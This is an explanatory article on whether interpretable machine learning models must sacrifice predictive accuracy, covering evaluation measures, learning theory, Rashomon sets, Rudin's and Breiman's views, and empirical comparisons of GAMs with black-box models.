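# The trade-off between interpretability and predictive performance in machine learning, and whether metadata can close the gap

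## What do interpretability, predictive performance and metadata mean?

Supervised machine learning fits a model to past cases with known outcomes so that it can predict the outcomes of new cases. Predictive performance is how well a model predicts outcomes for cases outside its training data. An interpretable model has a form that lets a person follow how it reaches a prediction. A black-box model, such as a deep neural network, is too complex for a person to follow directly. Many researchers hold that choosing an interpretable model means giving up some predictive performance. Metadata, or side information, is knowledge that someone uses to build or fit a model but that is not in the table of training inputs and outcomes. Using it might reduce that loss in performance.

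Imagine a hospital that records five measurements for every patient who arrives with a chest infection, and then notes whether the patient needed intensive care within a week. Its table has 1,000 rows, and 50 of those patients needed intensive care. Four of the rows look like this:

| Patient | Age | Temperature (°C) | Oxygen saturation (%) | Haemoglobin (g/dL) | CRP (mg/L) | Intensive care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
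| A | 81 | 38.9 | 88 | 10.2 | 210 | yes |
| B | 34 | 38.1 | 97 | 14.5 | 45 | no |
| C | 67 | 37.2 | 93 | 13.1 | 120 | no |
| D | 72 | 39.4 | 90 | 11.8 | 160 | yes |

The five measurements are the features (a model's input variables), and the last column is the outcome. CRP is C-reactive protein, a blood protein whose level rises with inflammation.

### Measuring predictive performance

A model that memorised the 1,000 rows would reproduce every outcome in them but would not help predict the outcome for a new patient. Researchers therefore fit the model on some of the rows and test it on the rest, called the held-out data. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz define predictive accuracy as the average loss on such data, where the loss is the distance between a prediction and the true value. Cross-validation repeats the process with a different part of the data held out each time, so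 that every row is used for testing once. A harder test uses patients from another hospital or a later year. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) call this external validation, and reserve "internal validation" for tests on the population that supplied the training data.

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model classifies correctly at a chosen cut-off. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 means the model ranks patients no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly. Squared error is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, and is called the Brier score when the predictions are probabilities.

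Suppose a model gives patients A, B, C and D a 60%, 10%, 30% and 40% risk of needing intensive care, and only A and D turn out to need it. With a cut-off at 50%, the model misses D, so its accuracy is 75%. Its AUC is still 1 because it ranks A and D above B and C. Its Brier score is 0.155.

The measures diverge further when the outcome is rare. In the full table, a model that predicts "no" for every patient is right 95% of the time. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, warns that accuracy can be high in such cases even when the model has no clinical value. The model's AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. Squared error can also mislead. Assigning every patient a 5% risk gives a Brier score of 0.0475, which is low only because few patients fell seriously ill.

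AUC also misses some errors, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model developed on data from 5,909 patients to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In an external validation on 894 women, it ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied, so its risk estimates were too low overall.

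### Overfitting and penalties

Overfitting happens when a model fits accidents of the training rows as if they were regularities. If three patients with a haemoglobin level near 13.1 happened to deteriorate, a flexible enough model can put a spike of risk at 13.1, and the spike will mislead on the next patient. A penalty is the usual remedy. It is a term added to the training objective that pushes a model's coefficients towards zero. For the lasso, a form of linear regression, training minimises

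½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼ βⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

where yᵢ is the outcome of patient i, xᵢⱼ is that patient's value on feature j, βⱼ is the coefficient of feature j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The left part measures the misfit. A coefficient stays away from zero only if it reduces the misfit by more than the penalty costs, and chance patterns in a handful of rows seldom do. The absolute values in the penalty have a useful side effect: they set many coefficients to exactly zero, which leaves a sparse model. Ridge regression penalises βⱼ² instead and shrinks coefficients without removing them. The elastic net, which Tay, Aghaeepour and colleagues (2020), in *Feature-weighted elastic net*, take as their starting point, mixes the two. Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation.

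Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses polynomials to argue that a flexible model need not overfit more than a small one. The example is a curve with terms up to x¹⁵, trained with a heavier penalty on the higher powers so that it uses them only where they are needed to fit the data. Across three simulated problems and a range of sample sizes, this curve did as well as or better than both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial. The penalty protected it from overfitting by favouring simple solutions without ruling out complex ones.

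Some models fit their training data perfectly, including the noise, and still predict new data well, which researchers call benign overfitting. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cites proofs that even linear regression can do this when it has more coefficients than data points, under explicit conditions on how the features vary together. A perfect score on the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model will predict well or badly, and its predictive performance can only be judged on held-out data.

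### The main families of models

A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. For a yes/no outcome, logistic regression converts the sum into a probability. With a lasso penalty, the hospital's model might use only age and oxygen saturation, which would make the formula short enough to fit on a pocket card.

A decision tree tests one condition after another, such as whether oxygen saturation is below 91 or the patient is over 70, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. A rule list is a series of if-then-else statements, and the first rule that applies determines the prediction. For example, a rule list might predict high risk if oxygen saturation is below 91 and CRP is above 150, else high risk if age is above 80, else low risk. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that every rule list is a one-sided tree,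 and that writing out each path to a leaf as a rule turns any tree into a rule list.

Penalties also work on trees, where they apply to the number of leaves instead of the size of coefficients. A tree may perform poorly because of the algorithm that searched for it, rather than because of a limit of trees in general. Standard algorithms grow a tree from the top and never go back to repair a bad split. Rudin and colleagues report that on a classic test problem, the standard CART algorithm produced a tree with 16 leaves and 69% test accuracy, while GOSDT, which searches for the best balance between accuracy and number of leaves, found one with 9 leaves and 73% test accuracy.

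A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each coefficient of a linear model with a curve, such as one for age and one for temperature, and adds the curves together. Unlike a straight line, the temperature curve can rise at both ends, because a very low temperature is as worrying in an infected patient as a very high one. A plain GAM cannot express that a high CRP matters more in older patients than in younger ones, so some versions add a few two-feature terms. The explainable boosting machine is a widely used modern GAM that builds its curves from many small trees.

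Boosted trees can use several features together. The algorithm fits a small tree, then fits another to the errors that remain, and repeats this, often for hundreds of rounds. The sum of the trees is not readable, even though each tree is. A neural network passes the features through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this as building a complicated function by composing simpler ones. Networks can also start from raw inputs, such as the pixels of an X-ray, that have no meaning individually.

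### Senses of interpretability

"Interpretable" has no agreed technical meaning. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) divides the term's uses into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post hoc explanation, which offers other useful information about a model or its predictions after training. Suppose the hospital uses boosted trees and a doctor wants to know why patient D scored 40%. Software could give a post hoc explanation without making the boosted trees any more transparent. It could fit a small linear model to their predictions for patients much like D, and report that low oxygen saturation pushed the score up.

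Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that a post hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. Even an explanation that matches the black box's predictions may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that depended on race, and inferred that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so the approximation could depend on race even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history. Lipton is more tolerant of post hoc explanation, which does not affect predictive performance and may still inform people, but warns that it can be plausible and misleading.

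There are several kinds of transparency, which differ in what a person is supposed to understand. The first, simulatability, applies to the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take a patient's row and work through every calculation in reasonable time, as they easily can with the rule list above. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its family. Lipton points out that a linear model with thousands of features or a very deep tree may be harder to simulate than a compact neural network.

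A model is decomposable if each of its parts (inputs, coefficients and calculations) has an intuitive meaning, as each curve of a GAM does. Obscure inputs rule this out, for instance if the hospital had replaced its five measurements with anonymous composite scores. Even a clear coefficient can be misleading. In Lipton's example, the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

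Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns training. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but modern deep learning has no comparable guarantee. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the term to the process that turns inputs into outputs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three properties as nested levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That does not follow from Lipton's definitions, because a five-unit network is simulatable, being small enough to work through by hand, but its training has no such guarantee.

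Rudin's own definition is wider. An interpretable model is constrained in form so that it is "useful to someone, or obeys structural knowledge of the domain", such as additivity, a law of physics, or monotonicity (a prediction that moves in only one direction as a feature rises). If the hospital's boosted trees were constrained so that predicted risk never fell as oxygen saturation dropped, no doctor could simulate the model, but it would be consistent with something doctors know. Rudin places such lightly constrained models at the opposite end of a spectrum from fully transparent ones, and Rudin and colleagues generally prefer full transparency for tables like the hospital's. Still, two papers can both report an "interpretable" model when a clinician could work through only one of them.

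### Five kinds of metadata

Every table contains some outside knowledge, because somebody decided which measurements, such as oxygen saturation, were worth recording. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) counts only knowledge that exists separately from the data and enters the learning process explicitly. In the hospital, such knowledge could take five forms.

Co-data are facts about the features, which are the columns of the data table. For example, temperature and CRP both track inflammation, and an earlier study may have found oxygen saturation to be the strongest predictor. Tay and colleagues call such facts "features of features" and store them in a second table with one row per feature. Their examples are a gene's biological pathway and a pixel's position in an image.

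Column names and descriptions are the plain text in the header and the data dictionary, such as "CRP (mg/L), a blood marker of inflammation". A person or a language model can use this text, but an ordinary fitting algorithm discards it and would give the same result if the column were called x₅.

Concept labels describe individual examples. Suppose the hospital also stores a chest X-ray for each patient, and a radiologist marks each image for "fluid around the lung" or "shadow in the lower lobe". These labels name what a doctor would look for, and are separate from both the pixels and the outcome. Concept bottleneck models first predict the labels, then use those predictions to predict the outcome.

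Equations and constraints state relations that must hold. The rule that risk never falls as oxygen saturation drops is a constraint. An equation might come from physiology, where the oxygen content of blood is roughly proportional to haemoglobin multiplied by saturation, so the two columns should be multiplied together. Von Rueden and colleagues also list logic rules, differential equations and knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts.

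Privileged information is available during training but not when a prediction is made. For example, the hospital knows how patient A's CRP changed over the three days after admission, but it doesn't know this for a new patient. If that column were used as an ordinary feature, it would inflate the score on held-out rows and then be missing at admission, when the doctor needs the prediction. It can legitimately help if it is used only to guide training. *Patterns for Learning with Side Information* (Jonschkowski, Höfer and Brock, 2015) gives a small example in which someone must guess the function that turns 3 into 14, 5 into 30 and 2 into 9. The intermediate values 9, 25 and 4 make it easier to see that the function squares the number and adds five, and nobody has to supply them once the function is known.

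These kinds of metadata overlap. For example, a radiologist's labels are also usually available only during training, and a fact about a feature may come from its written description.

Meta-features are summary statistics of a whole dataset, such as the hospital's 1,000 rows, five features and 5% outcome rate. *Characterizing classification datasets* (2018) also describes "landmarking" measures, which record how well simple, fast algorithms do on the data. Meta-features are used to choose an algorithm, a task that *Data Understanding Survey* (2025) traces to a formulation by Rice. Anyone can compute them from the table itself, so unlike metadata, they add no outside knowledge about infections or patients. Billa and colleagues used them to forecast which interpretable methods would do best across 216 datasets, and succeeded where the outcome was a number but not where it was a yes or no, as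 it is in the hospital.

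## Why would a simpler model predict less well?

The usual argument for a trade-off is that requiring a model to be interpretable leaves fewer models to choose from. The best model in a small set cannot beat the best model in a larger set that contains the small one, so the requirement can only lower predictive performance or leave it unchanged.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, put this in symbols. Let H be the set of all models under consideration and H_I the set of interpretable ones among them. The risk R(h) is the probability that model h misclassifies a new case. Since every model in H_I is also in H,

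min R(h) over H ≤ min R(h) over H_I

Suppose the hospital from the previous section considers every possible decision tree, but its doctors will only accept trees with at most six leaves. This rule doesn't hurt predictions if the best tree has six leaves or fewer, but if the best tree has forty, the best one the doctors accept may predict less well. The same reasoning applies however interpretability is defined, as long as somebody can sort models into acceptable and unacceptable ones without looking at the training data.

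### Breiman's dilemma and the DARPA chart

The best-known statement of the trade-off comes from Leo Breiman, a statistician who helped invent the CART tree algorithm. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) divides statistics into two cultures. Data modellers assume a form for the process that produced the data, such as a linear regression, and draw conclusions from the coefficients. Algorithmic modellers treat that process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on held-out data. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture, and wanted more of them to use the second's methods.

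Breiman thought simpler models would tend to be less accurate, and used the name "Occam" for "the conflict between simplicity and accuracy". Rudin (2025) collects the relevant passages in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. In one, Breiman gives decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. In another, he says linear regression is readable but usually less accurate than a neural network.

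DARPA, the US defence research agency, later spread the same idea with a chart in its 2016 announcement of a research programme on explainable AI. The chart shows learning methods becoming less explainable as their performance rises. Rudin objects that the chart isn't based on data and that its axes have no units. A chart based on data would also depend on which methods were chosen. Comparing CART, from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 is a poor test of interpretable models in general.

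### Approximation error and estimation error

The argument about sets compares the best model in each set. In practice nobody knows which model that is, and a training algorithm has to choose one using a limited number of cases. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore split the risk of the chosen model, ĥ, into two parts:

R(ĥ) = min R(h) over H + [R(ĥ) − min R(h) over H]

The first part, the approximation error, is the risk of the best model in the set. The second, the estimation error, is the extra risk from choosing a different model because of chance patterns in the training data. The inequality above applies only to the approximation error. A smaller set often has a lower estimation error because it has fewer ways to fit those patterns.

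Some invented figures show how the two can pull in opposite directions:

| Training cases | Set of models | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | all | 10% | 6% | 16% |
| 1,000 | interpretable only | 12% | 2% | 14% |
| 100,000 | all | 10% | 0.6% | 10.6% |
| 100,000 | interpretable only | 12% | 0.2% | 12.2% |

The restriction lowers the total error with 1,000 cases and raises it with 100,000. The approximation errors are the same in both halves of the table.

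Estimation errors in the table fall tenfold when the data grow a hundredfold, which follows a standard result in learning theory. Suppose that training picks the model with the fewest errors on m training cases. Its estimation error is at most twice the largest gap between training error and true risk anywhere in the set. With probability at least 1 − δ, that gap is no larger than a constant times

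√((d + log(1/δ)) / m)

Here d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest group of cases that the models in the set can label in every possible way. For linear rules with two features, d is 3 because they can produce every labelling of three points that do not lie on a line, but cannot do this for any four points.

### When a restriction hurts

Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability can occur. If the number of training cases far exceeds the VC dimension of the larger set of models, estimation error is small whether or not the choice is restricted to interpretable models. The effect on accuracy then depends on whether the interpretable set contains a model close to the best one. If it does, requiring interpretability barely reduces accuracy. Otherwise there is a trade-off that more data will not remove.

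With fewer cases, a restriction can lower estimation error enough to make up for the lost flexibility, but this is not guaranteed. The VC dimension describes the worst possible data, so even a very flexible set of models may have little room to overfit the data that actually occur. A huge model can still predict well, as in the benign overfitting described in the previous section.

A large set also has an advantage when its best model makes almost no errors. Its estimation error can then shrink in proportion to C/m instead of √(C/m), where C measures the capacity of the set and m is the number of training cases. For example, with 10,000 training cases, a large set might have a capacity of 100 and an interpretable set a capacity of 10. If only the large set contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error is on the order of 100/10,000, or 0.01, compared with √(10/10,000), or about 0.03,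 for the interpretable set. Restricting the choice to interpretable models then increases both the estimation error and the error of the best available model.

Requiring a model to be interpretable can also make it harder to train. A doctor could easily read a rule made of three "and" conditions joined by "or", such as "predict high risk if saturation is low and CRP is high, or if the patient is over 80 and has a fever, or if haemoglobin and saturation are both low". But even when some rule of this form classifies every case correctly, no algorithm can reliably find a good one in a reasonable time as the number of features grows, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

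The problem becomes manageable if the analyst gives up the readable form. Any such rule is equivalent to a long list of three-part "or" conditions that must all hold. With n yes/no features, the analyst creates a new feature for each of the (2n)³ possible conditions, and a fast algorithm can then find which ones to include. With 20 features, that means 64,000 new ones. The number of training cases needed also grows roughly with n³ instead of n. The larger set of rules still contains every readable one, so requiring a readable rule need not raise approximation error in this example, but it does make a good rule harder to find.

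### How one feature can close a gap

Two switches control the light on many staircases. The light is on when exactly one switch is up, a pattern known as exclusive or (XOR). Let x₁ and x₂ equal 1 when a switch is up and 0 when it is down, and suppose that the four combinations are equally frequent:

| x₁ | x₂ | Light on? | x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
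| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A linear rule predicts "on" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. To get all four rows right, it would need b ≤ 0, w₂ + b > 0, w₁ + b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. Both can't hold, so every linear rule gets at least one row wrong. Predicting "on" whenever either switch is up gets three right, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. More data cannot raise it, because the remaining 25 percentage points are approximation error.

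Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third feature gives the formula in the last column, which matches the outcome in every row and is still a linear model with only three terms. The gap between the linear model and a neural network came from the choice of features.

A decision tree with four leaves also gets every row right, but a standard tree algorithm may not find it. Such an algorithm chooses each split by its immediate benefit, and the first split has none, because knowing the position of one switch leaves the chance of light at 50%.

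An electrician would know that the combination of the switches matters. An analyst who didn't know this could add the product of every pair of features. The hospital's five features would need 10 products, but a table with 1,000 features would need 499,500, and each one gives the model another way to fit chance patterns in the data. Adding only the right product raises the VC dimension from 3 to 4. Outside knowledge can therefore reduce approximation error while adding very little estimation error.

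Breiman describes a case from the 1970s in which the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to tell whether a compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of its fragments. The data covered 30,000 compounds with known structures. Two standard statistical methods were hard to adapt to spectra of varying length. Breiman used what chemists knew about how chlorine shows up in a spectrum to write 1,500 yes/no questions that would work on any spectrum. A decision tree built from these questions was 95% accurate, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without.

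### Many good models

The XOR example shows that a simple model can fall short, but another line of theory tries to explain why simple models often do well. Breiman noticed that many very different models tend to fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made the idea measurable. Let F be a set of models, L̂(f) the error of model f on the training data, and f̂ the model with the lowest such error. For a chosen tolerance θ, the Rashomon set is

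{ f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of F. If the best tree misclassifies 10% of training cases and θ is 0.01, every tree with an error of up to 11% is in the Rashomon set. If 2,000 out of a million trees qualify, the ratio is 0.2%. The ratio depends on both F and the data, since adding many inaccurate models to F would lower it.

Semenova and colleagues argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. If 1% of a set of 100,000 complex models have a true risk close to the best, and the simple models are a random sample from that set, then a sample of 526 is very likely to include at least one good model. They show that, with a probability of at least 99%, the lowest training error in the sample will be close to the true risk of the best complex model. The gap depends on the tolerance and the amount of data. The sample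 needs only 104 models if 5% of the complex models are good, but 5,156 if only 0.1% are.

But interpretable models are not a random sample of complex ones, and the paper calls this example artificial. In the XOR problem, every linear rule misses the good region, no matter how many there are. Nobody can check the key condition directly, because it concerns errors on future cases.

A second theorem replaces random sampling with two other assumptions. Every good complex model must have a simple model close to it, and a small change in a model must cause only a small change in its loss. If the Rashomon set is also large enough to hold many well-separated models, it contains at least as many simple ones. Much of this result comes from the first assumption, because a simple model close enough to the best complex model would be good regardless of the size of the Rashomon set.

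The assumption that a simpler model predicts less well is plausible for some problems and not for others. The paper cites a result on approximating a smooth function of d features by dividing the feature space into N fixed regions and giving each one a constant value. The guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving it takes 32 times as many regions with five features and about a million times as many with twenty, which is too many for anyone to read.

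If several very different algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed. Semenova and colleagues suggest running a few standard algorithms before starting that search, because doing so takes much less computation.

### Does noise favour simple models?

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points to randomness in the outcome as a reason so many good models exist. Two patients with identical measurements may fare differently because of things nobody recorded.

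Their argument starts by showing that noise makes a model's measured error less stable. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, and chance flips 20% of the outcomes. Its error rises to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. The variance of its loss on a single case, which is the error rate times one minus the error rate, rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. Higher variance allows a wider gap between performance on the training data and on new data. An analyst who notices this gap in cross-validation will choose a simpler set of models. The Rashomon ratio, which is the share of models in a set that perform well, tends to be larger in this simpler set.

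Semenova and colleagues prove parts of this argument and support the rest with experiments. They prove that variance rises under several kinds of noise. Their evidence that analysts then choose simpler models comes from experiments on four datasets, in which cross-validation selected shallower trees as the researchers flipped more labels. They also prove that the Rashomon ratio is larger for shallower trees under certain conditions, including that each leaf of a good tree classifies clearly more training cases correctly than incorrectly. Measurements on 19 datasets agree with this. They acknowledge that the overall link between noise and the Rashomon measures rests mostly on experiments.

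This argument doesn't fully establish that interpretable models will match black boxes. A high Rashomon ratio in a set of simple models means that many of them come close to the best simple model, which may be poor. Only the cross-validation step compares simple models with complex ones, and it can lead to a smaller black box rather than an interpretable model. In the same experiments, noise reduced the best number of trees in a boosted model, but a sum of fewer trees can still be unreadable. The effect of variance also fades as the data grow, so a complex model may predict better in a large enough dataset even if the outcomes are noisy.

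Suppose chance flips the outcome in the staircase light example 20% of the time. The model with the product feature is then right in 80% of cases, and the best linear rule without it is right in 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%. Noise has narrowed the gap from 25 points to 15. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that label noise forces analysts to simplify even when a complex process produced the data. Simplifying is often good advice when data are scarce, but using a linear rule here would still lower accuracy by 15 points.

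### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin draws a stronger conclusion from the theory, that a large Rashomon effect and a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity generally cannot occur together. The claim requires that there be enough noise to produce many good models and that the simple models be able to approximate the complex ones well. The noisy XOR problem violates the second condition.

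Rudin also limits the claim mainly to tables with meaningful columns and uncertain outcomes, such as medical records, where Rudin expects sparse trees and GAMs to be accurate enough for most purposes. In vision and language, Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate problems where the label involves almost no chance, such as whether a photograph contains a chair.

On this view, Breiman saw a trade-off because the simple models of the time were too weak. A GAM can represent a risk of reoffending that falls with age and then levels off, which a linear model cannot do. Breiman also judged decision trees by CART's results. There was little alternative in 1984, but the comparison with GOSDT in the previous section shows that CART can miss better trees.

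One of Rudin's best-known examples is a rule list for predicting whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that, on data from Broward County in Florida, this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that uses more than 130 factors. The comparison is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS but weaker evidence about complex models in general, because, according to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS by hand and it might well be interpretable if its owner published it. Rudin also cites more relevant studies, in which standard machine learning methods did no better than interpretable ones at the same task.

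The original argument about sets assumes a fixed table of data, but analysts usually revise theirs after fitting a first model. Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes from records that included typed repair notes and cable data going back to the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But power engineers could read the simpler models, and their comments, which drew on knowledge that wasn't in the table, exposed errors in the data and false assumptions. Correcting these improved accuracy far more than changing the algorithm did.

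### The cost in expert labour

Rudin concedes that all of this takes work. Someone has to decide what "interpretable" means for the task, construct meaningful features and often solve a hard optimisation problem. Training a black box is much easier if the data are clean and complete, and many organisations have no one with the skills to build an interpretable model. So even where an accurate interpretable model exists, a team with a fixed budget may get better predictions from a black box.

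Better software can reduce some of this work. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by adding, removing and rounding terms by hand, and an algorithm called RiskSLIM proved useful for this task. The algorithm behind the arrest rules took under a minute to find the best possible list for a chosen balance of errors and length. Judging which features make sense to a doctor and spotting that a column is wrong are harder to automate. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time. This argument is persuasive for bail or intensive care, but less so for low-stakes predictions.

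### Putting a price on interpretability

An analyst can measure the trade-off for a given dataset. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, start from the idea that people read a model one piece at a time. A linear model grows by one coefficient at each step, and a tree by one split. The simplest measure of complexity is the number of steps needed to build the model. The analyst finds the model with the lowest error for each number of steps, and the resulting curve shows how much higher the error is when the model is built in fewer steps.

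Their toy example predicts a child's age from height and weight, two features with a correlation of 0.9. With no features, the mean squared error is 2.04. The best model with height alone has an error of 0.42, and the best model with both has 0.25. Leaving out weight therefore costs 0.17. The full model is

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

in standardised units. Its negative coefficient for weight is odd, because heavier children tend to be older. Someone who read that term first would have a model with an error of 4.74, which is much worse than no model at all. Starting with height makes more sense, even though both routes end at the same formula.

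Bertsimas and colleagues therefore also count the errors of the partial models built on the way to the full one. An adjustable weight, γ, controls how much the early steps matter. A high γ favours models with few terms, while a low γ favours models whose first few terms are already accurate. The measured loss of accuracy from choosing an interpretable model depends on γ, so two analysts with the same data can reach different figures because they disagree about what makes a model readable.

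How much worse a simpler model predicts also depends on whether we measure its error on the training data or on held-out data. On the training data, the best model with more steps can never do worse than the best with fewer, for the reason given at the start of this section. The simpler model can predict better only on held-out data.

### Settling the conflict by purpose

The philosophers Grote and Buchholz say that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability exists only if nobody can have both in full and the choice between them is hard. Other philosophers hold that this choice requires a moral judgement about which errors are worse. Grote and Buchholz reply that in certain settings, the model's purpose settles the question.

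The first condition fails when an interpretable model is as accurate as any other. Here they rely on Rudin's work and on the COMPAS example, but they describe COMPAS as a complex machine learning model, which contradicts Rudin's own account. The second condition fails when either accuracy or interpretability clearly matters more than the other. Their example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Researchers can test its predictions as hypotheses in the laboratory, so they should choose the most accurate model available even if nobody understands how it works.

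The choice is easy in the AlphaFold case, but it still means a loss of understanding. Grote and Buchholz suggest that researchers might later train a simpler model to imitate the complex one, but note that nobody has yet done this with AlphaFold. They also observe that nobody has proved that the trade-off exists. The inequality between sets is a narrower result, because it concerns the best possible models and not the ones that training produces.

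Their argument works best when there is another way to check the predictions. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue similarly in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that astronomers should trust opaque methods for reconstructing images of black holes only where other methods provide an independent check, and that there is then little need to make the opaque methods interpretable. A hospital can check a model's overall record in the same way. But a doctor deciding whether to send patient D to intensive care cannot wait a week to see if the prediction was right, and both accuracy and a reason to doubt the model may matter for that decision.

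## How large is the accuracy gap in practice?

The theory in the previous section allows for a gap of any size, including none, so we need experiments to find its usual size. In most of the experiments in this section, the models received columns or raw inputs with no added metadata. On tables with meaningful columns, good interpretable models tend to come close to black boxes, although the strongest black boxes still beat them on most datasets. In language models, making the internal structure readable has so far reduced performance much more.

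### GAMs against black boxes on tables

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability on tabular data. They compared seven kinds of GAM with seven widely used machine learning methods on 20 datasets, and tuned every method, which took 68,500 model runs. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the design. Ten datasets had a yes/no outcome and ten a numerical one. Two of the seven rival methods were interpretable (linear or logistic regression, and decision trees), and five were black boxes (random forests, two kinds of boosted trees and two neural networks).

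That conclusion is fairly weak. Under a strict trade-off, every gain in interpretability would reduce accuracy, so a few GAMs that match the accuracy of black-box models are enough to rule it out. An analyst would still want to know how much accuracy a GAM loses on average, or on a particular table.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that had tested both kinds of model on the same real data, covering 430 datasets. Neither kind was consistently better on the most common measures, including AUC and R², the share of the outcome's variance that a model accounts for. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets, as one would expect if extra data reduce their estimation error, and on datasets with more features, but their advantage narrowed over time.

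The review has two weaknesses as a test of the trade-off. First, most of its networks were plain, fully connected ones, whereas *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on tabular data. Second, when a paper tried several versions of a model, the reviewers recorded the best one, which favours the kind of model that the original researchers experimented with more.

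Dimitriadis and colleagues ran their own GAM on TALENT, a benchmark of 300 tables. Without any tuning, it ranked 11th of 29 methods on numerical outcomes and 7th of 32 on classification. But their model includes a term for every pair of features, and they report that a version with only single-feature curves did less well. With 20 features, a reader would have to interpret 20 curves and 190 two-feature surfaces. Some surfaces also had peaks and dips in regions with no data to support them.

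These rankings apply when new cases resemble the old ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested what happens otherwise by using an algorithm to find a region of each dataset that was hard to predict from the rest. They then trained models on everything outside that region and tested them inside it. On the 22 datasets they kept for the comparison, they measured how far R² fell for their GAM and for LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree method. It fell less for the GAM on 18 of them. The GAM's advantage averaged 0.25, but two datasets account for more than 60% of the total advantage, and the median was about 0.12. A hospital that expects its patient population to change might therefore prefer a GAM even if boosted trees do slightly better on ordinary held-out data.

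### Comparing interpretable models with one another

Billa and colleagues ran a much larger study of 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, testing nine methods on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and seven on 79 datasets with yes/no outcomes. They conclude that modern interpretable models can be competitive, but they tested no black-box models, so the study cannot measure the accuracy gap. It does show how much accuracy depends on the choice of interpretable model.

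For numerical outcomes, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) ranked first. Three methods shared second place:

- symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data
- IGANN, a GAM that learns its curves with neural networks
- a lasso that can also use powers and products of the features

Plain linear models, decision trees and k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar past cases, performed worst. The EBM, symbolic regression and IGANN still performed best when the test data covered a different range of outcomes from the training data. An analyst who compared a black box only with a linear model would therefore often overstate how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model.

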